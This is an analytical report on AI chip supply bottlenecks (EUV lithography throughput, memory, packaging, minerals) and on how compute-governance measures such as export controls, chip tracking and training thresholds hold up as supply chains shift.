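Patel assumes 75 wafers an hour and 90 per cent uptime, which gives about 591,000 passes a year from each machine. A gigawatt of new chips a year therefore takes 3.4 machines, which he rounds up to 3.5. He expects about 700 machines to be in use by the end of 2030, enough for roughly 200 gigawatts a year if they were all used only for AI chips. Sam Altman's goal of a gigawatt a week for OpenAI would take about a quarter of that capacity.

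ASML's published speed is almost three times as high. The company's page on its current model, *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E*, specifies throughput at a dose of 30 millijoules of light per square centimetre. Paul van Gerven of the trade magazine Bits&Chips reports that the machine processes over 220 wafers an hour at that dose, compared with 160 for the previous model. CGTN's *ASML unveils EUV light source advance that could yield 50% more chips* (2026) reports that ASML expects 330 an hour by 2030.

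| Wafers an hour | Uptime | Basis | Machines per gigawatt | Ceiling with 700 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 80% | Chen's estimate from an order | 6.6 | 105 gigawatts a year |
| 75 | 90% | Patel | 3.4 | 207 |
| 220 | 90% | ASML's current model | 1.15 | 607 |
| 330 | 90% | ASML's target for 2030 | 0.77 | 911 |

The lowest figure comes from the lithography analyst Frederick Chen (2026), in *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026*. In March, SK Hynix reported an order worth about $8 billion, or roughly 40 machines. Chen assumes that 20 of them will support an extra 100,000 DRAM wafers a month, each needing five passes. Each machine then has to make only 25,000 passes a month, or 43 an hour. Chen suggests that either real production needs much higher doses than ASML's specification, which lengthens every exposure, or the machines stand idle more than people think. The result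 depends on the guess of 20 machines. If SK Hynix needed only ten for the extra wafers, each would have to make 87 passes an hour.

TSMC's output also points to a number closer to Patel's than to ASML's. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC made about 1.28 million 3-nanometre wafers and 2.17 million 5-nanometre wafers in 2025. At 20 passes per wafer, which is generous for the 5-nanometre ones, that comes to 69 million passes. TSMC had 56 per cent of the world's EUV machines in 2023, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success*. If it still had that share of the 250 to 300 machines Patel counts, each averaged about 450,000 passes, or 57 an hour at 90 per cent uptime. Machines in regular use probably did better, because the calculation leaves out some older processes and includes machines that TSMC was still preparing for 2-nanometre production.

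Patel's figure of 75 wafers an hour is reasonable for today's average but probably too low for 2030. AnandTech reports that TSMC doubled the number of wafers per machine per day between 2019 and 2023, partly by adjusting the dose and the light-sensitive coating. Patel says he left such improvements out for simplicity. *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that ASML's stronger light source should eventually allow 400 to 500 wafers an hour. Patel's assumption about uptime, however, may be too high. An older AnandTech article, *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime*, cites an ASML estimate that uptime averages around 75 per cent, or 85 per cent for customers who put off updates.

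The number of machines is less uncertain. ASML (2026) said in July that it could make about 65 standard EUV machines that year, planned to add 30 per cent in 2027 and was considering another 30 per cent in 2028. That would be about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. If ASML then kept making 110 a year, the world would have about 755 machines by the end of 2030, only 8 per cent more than Patel expected. If the new machines were also 50 per cent faster than the existing ones, the ceiling would rise to about 290 gigawatts. Later processes could lower it again if they need more passes per wafer.

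The choice of speed also changes when EUV becomes the limit. Patel expected about 20 gigawatts of new American capacity in 2026. At 75 wafers an hour, making the chips for it would occupy about a quarter of the existing machines. If AI's use of the machines doubles every year and the number of machines grows by 25 per cent a year, the headroom test gives three years, or the start of 2029, which agrees with Patel's forecast of 2028 or 2029. At 220 wafers an hour, it gives 5.3 years, or the spring of 2031. Both dates are too late because they leave out data centres in other countries.

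Spending more won't remove this limit quickly. The 3.5 machines needed for a gigawatt cost about $1.2 billion, while the finished data centre costs about $50 billion, so AI companies could afford to pay more for machines. But ASML can't make more machines without more of the light sources, mirrors and moving stages that go inside them. The suppliers of these parts employ few people with the right skills and can't train others quickly. ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September 2026, but ASML will also need its suppliers to expand.

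### What concentration can and can't predict

The HHI helps answer the other question, which is who could withhold a part. Akimitsu calculates it for each layer of the AI supply chain and finds that concentration generally rises from AI models back towards raw materials.

| Layer | HHI | Shares counted by |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | About 1,150 | Company |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | Company |
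| Chip-design software | 2,030 | Company |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | Company |
| Cobalt refining | 6,241 | Country |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | Company |
| Rare-earth processing | 8,100 | Country |
| Graphite processing | 8,649 | Country |
| Gallium production | 9,804 | Country |
| EUV lithography | 10,000 | Company |

Part of this gradient arises because Akimitsu counts minerals by country and most other layers by company, which raises the minerals' scores. The effect can be large. Akimitsu's index for AI developers is around 490 by company and over 5,500 by country. Copper mining scores only 1,206, though it is as far back in the chain as any layer. The difference in units doesn't inflate the high scores for packaging and EUV.

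Concentration in mining and refining can be compared directly because both are measured by country. Rare earths have a concentration score of 5,054 for mining and 8,100 for processing, and graphite goes from 6,114 to 8,649. Akimitsu concludes that most of this concentration comes from where companies built refineries, not from where the ore is. For forecasting, how long it takes to bring a new refinery online therefore matters more than the discovery of a new deposit.

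In a 2016 paper summarised by Akimitsu, the economists Jean-Noël Barrot and Julien Sauvagnat studied companies whose suppliers were hit by natural disasters. The companies suffered large losses too, mainly when the supplier made a specific input that was hard to replace. This supports checking for substitutes instead of relying on market share. A chip factory that loses its only source of a specialised film is in more trouble than one that loses a large supplier of a standard gas.

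Neither kind of evidence shows when a part will run short. The index for EUV has been 10,000 since ASML sold its first machine, so it can't explain why machines were plentiful in one year and scarce in another. Copper is among the least concentrated minerals, yet its price rose from about $6,200 a tonne in 2020 to about $13,100 in the first half of 2026. The disaster studies measure the sudden loss of a supplier, but most AI shortages came from demand growing faster than supply.

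### Surveys, markets and dated predictions

The evidence on whether expert surveys can predict chokepoints is mostly indirect. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated the cost of the largest training runs, but even a correct cost forecast would not have shown which part was about to run short. Engineers and purchasing managers might be better people to survey because they know which deliveries are late, but they usually can't disclose it.

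Prediction markets pay people for being right, so their prices should reflect new information quickly. The stock market does the same with far more money, yet Nvidia's sales forecast of May 2023 still surprised investors. A prediction market on a single part also needs a published number to settle the bets. ASML reports how many lithography machines it sells each quarter, so a market on those sales could work. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so traders would be betting on an analyst's estimate.

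A forecast should be precise enough to score, such as "ASML will sell at least 80 EUV machines in 2027, with a probability of 70 per cent". The usual score, where lower is better, is the squared difference between the probability and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This forecast would score 0.09 if it was right and 0.49 if it was wrong. Over many forecasts, the average shows whether the forecaster's confidence is justified.

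Patel's estimates were precise enough to check within months. He expected ASML to make about 70 EUV machines in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade. In July, ASML's own figures were 65 for 2026 and 85 for 2027, with about 110 possible in 2028. These exclude a newer, more expensive type of EUV machine, which Patel may have counted. If ASML does make 110 in 2028, it will reach his figure for 2030 two years early.

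### The likeliest constraints from 2027 to 2030

The table ranks six candidates by how likely each is to limit the world's supply of working AI chips for at least a year between 2027 and 2030. A separate column ranks them as chokepoints, by how much harm a company or government could do by withholding them. Both rankings are judgements, and the order of power equipment, optics and substrates is especially uncertain.

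| Part | Rank as a bottleneck | Rank as a chokepoint | What would prove the bottleneck rank wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory factories | 1 | 4 | The 2-gigabyte DDR5 chip that cost $48 in September 2026 falls below $24 by the end of 2027, while TSMC is still short of wafers |
| EUV machines | 2 | 1 | ASML has unsold EUV capacity in 2028 |
| Power equipment | 3 | 5 | Chip designers store finished AI chips for two quarters in a row because customers lack power |
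| Optics | 4 | 6 | The main laser makers report spare capacity by the end of 2027 |
| Substrates | 5 | 3 | Nvidia or TSMC names substrates as its main limit for two quarters in a row |
| Refined minerals | 6 | 2 | A lack of one mineral stops a leading-edge chip factory for a month |

**Memory factories** come first because data centres already take roughly 70 per cent of memory output. At the growth rates assumed for logic, that share would reach 100 per cent in about eight months, and few large factories will open before 2028. Each new generation of HBM also takes more wafers per gigabyte. If the DRAM price fell while wafers were still scarce, that would show the memory shortage had eased first. Memory ranks lower as a chokepoint, though, because three companies in two countries make nearly all HBM and a fourth supplier is growing in China.

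**EUV machines** are likely to become the tighter limit towards the end of the decade. Xinhua reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that the supply planned for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand. But customers who fear a shortage may be ordering more machines than they need, so unsold capacity in 2028 would be strong evidence against this ranking. New memory factories need EUV machines too, so a shortage of machines could first appear as a shortage of memory. EUV machines are the strongest chokepoint of the six because ASML has no competitor.

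**Power equipment** has lead times as long as those of chip factories. Akimitsu cites estimates of four to eight years for a new transmission line and about 2,600 gigawatts of generators and storage waiting to connect to the grid. Power equipment ranks third because AI companies have found ways around the grid. A pile of unused chips would show that these workarounds had stopped working. Three companies make most large gas turbines, but other kinds of generator can replace those turbines.

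**Optics** are already in short supply, and each new generation of chips needs faster links. But several companies in different countries make the lasers and transceivers, and their factories are smaller and simpler than those that make memory or processors, so the shortage is more likely to ease by 2028. If laser makers had spare capacity before then, optics would rank below substrates.

**Substrates** rank below optics because the evidence that they hold back AI chips is weaker, and the supply of glass cloth should grow from about 2027. Larger packages could use up the extra supply faster than expected. They rank higher as a chokepoint, though, because substrates depend on materials from a few Japanese companies.

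**Refined minerals** are an unlikely bottleneck because chips use so little of them and factories can hold stocks. The greater danger is that a government deliberately restricts supply, as China did with rare earths in 2025. If a mineral shortage forced a factory to close, we would know that stocks and substitutes offer less protection than we assumed in this ranking.

All six rankings also depend on demand. If AI's use of a part grew more slowly than supply for a year or two, headroom would increase, and a factory that in 2026 seemed likely to open too late could open during a glut. ASML's 110 machines a year would then be more than its customers wanted, even though it would still be the only company selling them.

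## Compute governance when the chokepoint moves

Governments can steer AI by denying hardware to some buyers, by tracking it, or by setting rules for anyone who uses a lot of it. Most of these measures still work when a different part becomes scarce. A new supplier outside the rules is a bigger problem, because it can defeat an export ban and leave a chip register incomplete. Rules based on the amount of computing used in training are the most fragile, since developers need less of it each year for the same result.

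### Why computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that computing power has four properties that make it governable:

- It is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, even before networking and cooling, and needs a large building.
- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it.
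- It is quantifiable. Officials can count chips and measure their speed.
- Its supply chain is concentrated. A few companies dominate several of the steps.

Chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because people can't copy them, and while one company is using a chip, another can't. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so a government could track them without monitoring phones or laptops.

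Each kind of measure depends on some of these properties more than others.

| Measure | Example | Properties it needs most |
|---|---|---|
| Denying a part | No EUV machines for China | Excludability, concentration |
| Tracking finished chips | A register of every AI chip and its owner | Quantifiability, concentration |
| Features built into chips | A chip that can prove where it is | Excludability, concentration |
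| Monitoring data centres and cloud services | Cloud companies report their largest customers | Detectability, quantifiability |
| Training thresholds | Extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Quantifiability, detectability |

Denial is the simplest policy to run because officials don't need to know what anyone does with the chips. For the same reason, it blocks harmless uses along with dangerous ones. A register is more selective, but somebody has to record each sale and check that the chips stay where their owners say they are.

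Features built into chips could do some of that checking. Ansari grades 20 hardware measures by how close they are to use. One of the more developed is a chip that answers coded messages from servers at known locations. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. Another measure, which needs more research, is a chip that slows to 1 per cent of its normal speed unless a regulator renews its licence. Both depend on chip design being concentrated, because a government then has to persuade only a few designers to add the feature.

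Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, since they need this for billing. Researchers have also trained software to recognise AI training from power use and network traffic, and Ansari reports that it was right 95 per cent of the time. But nobody has systematically tested it on customers trying to hide what they were doing. Training thresholds, such as the 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act, have a similar weakness, because regulators have no independent way to check the figures that developers report.

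### How each measure copes with change

The table tests the five measures against four changes. The ratings are judgements, and they assume that governments don't rewrite the rules in response.

| Measure | Scarce part comes from another country | New supplier appears | Chip design changes | AI needs less computing, or trains across many sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denying a part | Holds while chips still need the old part; denying the new one takes the other country's help | Fails if the newcomer sells to the target | Weakens if the rule defines the part by its performance | Weakens, because fewer or older chips are enough |
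| Tracking finished chips | Holds if inspectors can work in that country | Weakens until inspectors reach the newcomer | Holds, because inspectors can count chips whatever their speed | Holds, but small losses matter more |
| Features built into chips | Holds, because the feature is in the processor | Fails for a new designer's chips unless it adds the feature | Weakens, because engineers must add the feature to each design | Holds for location, weakens for limits on speed or links |
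| Monitoring data centres and cloud services | Holds, because a site needs power whoever made its chips | Holds for the same reason | Mostly holds, though efficient chips fit in smaller sites | Holds for known sites, fails for hidden ones |
| Training thresholds | Holds, because the rule doesn't mention parts | Holds on paper, but untracked chips make cheating easier | Mostly holds, but misses chips that are good at running models | Fails unless regulators keep lowering the threshold |

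Governments lose little control when a different part becomes scarce, because control doesn't depend on scarcity. When HBM overtook packaging as the main limit in 2025, AI chips still needed TSMC's packaging, so a government that could withhold it in 2024 could still do so. But South Korea gained leverage, and American officials had to write their 2024 memory rule so that it covered Samsung's factories there.

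The effect of a new supplier depends on where it is and who it will sell to. If Intel packages more AI chips, TSMC loses some power over its customers, but the American government can still stop both companies from supplying China. CXMT's HBM is a bigger problem for American controls, because CXMT is Chinese and can sell it to Huawei.

A rule that relies on one number can fail when chip designs change. The H20, for example, stayed under a limit on arithmetic while having plenty of memory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that uses two numbers. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the race to superintelligent AI. The treaty would require monitoring for any linked set of chips with more arithmetic capacity or more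 memory than 16 H100s. Under the arithmetic limit alone, an owner could link 106 H20s without monitoring. The memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes reduces that to 13.

A new kind of memory might still get round both limits if the treaty didn't count it. Sastry and colleagues advise regulators to review their thresholds at least once a year, which is easier for a national agency than for a treaty with many members. Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's technical director change some limits immediately for 30 days. After that, the United States and China would both have to approve the changes.

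Developers can evade training thresholds in several ways even if chips stay the same. Ansari describes how a developer could train a large model, never release it and use it to teach a smaller one that stays under the limit. A developer can also adjust an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train it originally, or divide the work among cloud companies. In a RAND analysis that Ansari cites, a developer could disguise a training run of 5.8 × 10²³ operations as 58 runs of 10²² each.

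How much this matters depends on what the threshold is for. Sastry and colleagues note that the computing needed for any given ability falls over time, while the computing needed for the best models has kept rising. A threshold that rises with the industry can therefore keep identifying the leading developers, but it can't keep a particular dangerous ability away from everyone else. That would require a threshold that falls until it covers ordinary users.

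### What fails as fewer chips are enough

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine eight proposals for international AI agreements and ask what would happen as the number of chips needed to break the rules fell. They divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing violations at monitored sites, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. They conclude that finding hidden chips would become impractical first.

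The problem is that small data centres look like other buildings.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 megawatts | A site that is difficult to conceal even on purpose |
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those at hospitals and supermarkets |
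| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Electricity records have the same problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A 0.1-megawatt site also uses about as much electricity as a medium-sized business, of which there are millions.

The dividing line of about 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on little evidence, mainly from one program that searched satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the test didn't include owners who were hiding their data centres, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might conceal 10,000 chips or more.

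Monitoring known chips depends less on how many chips a violation takes, because inspectors check every chip. Tracking new chips also still works, although losing a few in transit becomes more serious as that number falls. Controls on chip factories weaken later. Nobody can secretly build a factory for today's best AI chips, but a smaller, simpler factory might be enough if older chips became dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden data centres to become a problem before then, because even a simple factory is easier to spot than the few chips needed to break the rules.

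They don't estimate when any of this will happen. A rough answer comes from the rate at which better algorithms reduce the computing needed for the same result:

*years until a smaller cluster is enough = ln(present size ÷ smaller size) ÷ ln(yearly improvement)*

Scher and colleagues use a threefold improvement per year, while *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100-equivalents today and the training time stays the same.

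| Yearly improvement | Until 10,000 are enough | Until 100 are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 3 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 1.7 years |

At the slowest rate, governments could find most of the relevant sites for about two years and would have a few more years to prepare for smaller ones. At the fastest, they would have less time than it takes to negotiate most treaties. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on AI algorithms as well as chips, which they acknowledge is controversial. Compliance with research restrictions would also be much harder to check than the number of chips.

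Training across many sites makes the problem worse. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers on several continents. One project exchanged results between its sites only once every 38 minutes, which makes the traffic hard to recognise. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues allows sets of up to 16 H100s to go unmonitored, partly because one such set would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, above which the treaty bans training runs. But a hundred sets together could get there in about a week if they lost no speed to slow connections. The treaty forbids owners from linking them, so inspectors would have to detect the links. Barnett suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but doubts that this would catch a skilled adversary.

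For similar reasons, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. This works only for chips made after tracking begins. Koopmanschap and Barten write that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's records can be traced to a company that owns them. They expect that further work would trace all but about a million, which would be enough for 100 hidden sites of 10,000 chips each.

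### Counting chips at packaging plants

Suppose governments had signed a treaty in 2025 to count AI chips as they left packaging plants. Almost all high-end AI chips passed through TSMC's plants, so inspectors would have had few places to visit. Now suppose several other firms learn to package these chips, while the same three companies make all the HBM.

Here is an invented year in which the industry makes 10 million AI chips with eight stacks of HBM each. TSMC packages 6 million of them and the new firms package 4 million. If inspectors still visit only TSMC, they miss 40 per cent of the chips. They can discover the gap by counting memory too:

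*missing stacks = stacks shipped − stacks in counted chips − stacks scrapped − stacks in storage*

The memory makers report shipping 82 million stacks. The chips counted at TSMC contain 48 million, and inspectors confirm that one million more were scrapped and another million are in storage. The other 32 million are missing, which is enough for 4 million chips. The inspectors now know how many chips they missed, but not where those chips are. To find out, the treaty's members could forbid the memory makers to supply any packaging firm that refuses inspections. The HBM chokepoint would then help enforce a chip count that can no longer rely on packaging alone.

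Total shipments of HBM stacks alone would not be accurate enough, because a 1 per cent error would be 820,000 stacks, enough for more than 100,000 chips. Makers would have to mark each stack, and inspectors would have to match the marks to finished chips. Inspectors would also need to follow the chips to a data centre, because buyers can remove the HBM from some packages and reuse it.

Some AI chips don't use HBM, so inspectors should also count processor dies. If every registered design used two dies and eight HBM stacks, inspectors would expect four stacks for each die. A surplus of dies could mean somebody was making chips with another kind of memory. It could also mean a memory shortage had left dies in storage, so inspectors would have to check the warehouses before accusing anyone.

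Moving part of the count to HBM also changes which governments must agree. The three memory makers are based in South Korea and the United States, which could both sign a treaty. Taiwan's position is harder, because China doesn't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections, in which Taiwan accepts visits from the International Atomic Energy Agency under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Counting memory doesn't remove the need for such an arrangement, because most of the processor dies still come from Taiwan.

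The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would work fairly well in this case. It covers HBM and logic chip production, as well as testing, packaging and assembly. A factory that inspectors can't monitor must stop making AI chips, so a new packaging firm in a member country would have to admit inspectors before it started. The treaty can't impose this on countries that haven't joined, so it relies on denying them chips and chipmaking machines, and on sanctions or stronger measures if that fails.

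The draft would also help keep the supply chain concentrated. Sales of AI chips between members would normally go ahead, but any transfer of equipment for making AI chips would need the consent of both the United States and China. China could therefore block Intel from buying an EUV machine, and the United States could block a purchase by a Chinese firm. This rule would make new factories easier to track, but chip companies would probably oppose it strongly, especially during a shortage.

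### How long will concentration last?

Koopmanschap and Barten think the supply chain is unlikely to spread out in the next few years. Barnett agrees that a new way of making advanced chips without huge factories is unlikely soon, because past manufacturing methods took decades to mature. The slow development of EUV supports both views. The prediction is weaker for packaging and HBM, where new suppliers are already appearing. A policy that relies on there being only one supplier of EUV machines may therefore last much longer than one that relies on there being only three suppliers of HBM.

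Barnett is more worried that governments will act too late. Officials who refuse inspections can change their minds later, but it would be difficult to recover chips that had spread to many small owners and almost impossible to undo a better algorithm. Barnett recommends tracking existing chips now, limiting direct sales to small buyers and letting them rent computing from large data centres instead. Barnett also recommends restricting exports of chipmaking machines so that fewer countries have factories to inspect.

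Features built into chips may arrive late even if governments start soon. Ansari cites an estimate that meters and similar features would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. If work began at the end of 2026, the features would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then China might be mass-producing chips with its own EUV machines.

The last step may take less than the estimated four years. If the world's stock of AI computing power grows 2.5 times a year, then three years after a feature is introduced, chips sold before it would make up only about 6 per cent of the stock. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share. The 20 million or so H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would be enough for 200 clusters of 100,000. Some will fail or be retired, but a secret project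 would need only a small part of them.

Acting early also carries risks. Sastry and colleagues warn that a register could expose trade secrets, invade privacy and give governments too much power over an important industry. A government can justify these risks more easily if it expects to need strict limits on AI. If it doubts it will ever need them, it could start with the least intrusive steps, such as requiring sellers to record who buys large numbers of chips.

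Controls can also reduce the concentration of supply they rely on. Sastry and colleagues warn that denying a country chips gives it more reason to build a separate supply chain that outsiders couldn't use to govern its AI. In Ansari's game-theory model, very strict export controls speed up a rival's innovation, while very loose ones allow constant evasion. The model shows how this could happen but doesn't establish whether current controls are too strict.

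This is a problem for Barnett's advice. Export controls on machines keep factories concentrated for now, but they also give the excluded country a stronger reason to make its own machines. Tracking chips should give countries less reason to do this, because a country that accepts inspectors can still buy chips. A government might still want its own machines to make some chips that foreign inspectors couldn't see, particularly for its armed forces.

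A shortage gives governments another reason to restrict exports, because each chip sold abroad may be one fewer at home. The United States, for example, allows H200 sales to China only if they don't delay domestic orders. The strength of this argument depends on which input is scarce. Two H200s contain 282 gigabytes of HBM, almost as much as one B300, so when memory is short, selling them to China could leave an American buyer without the better chip. But the H200 doesn't use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, so if 3-nanometre wafers are the only limit on making Rubin GPUs, cancelling the sale won't produce any more of them.

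High prices also help new suppliers. A phone maker that can't get enough memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron has more reason to buy from CXMT. The profits can help CXMT pay for HBM production, which would weaken American controls on selling HBM to China.
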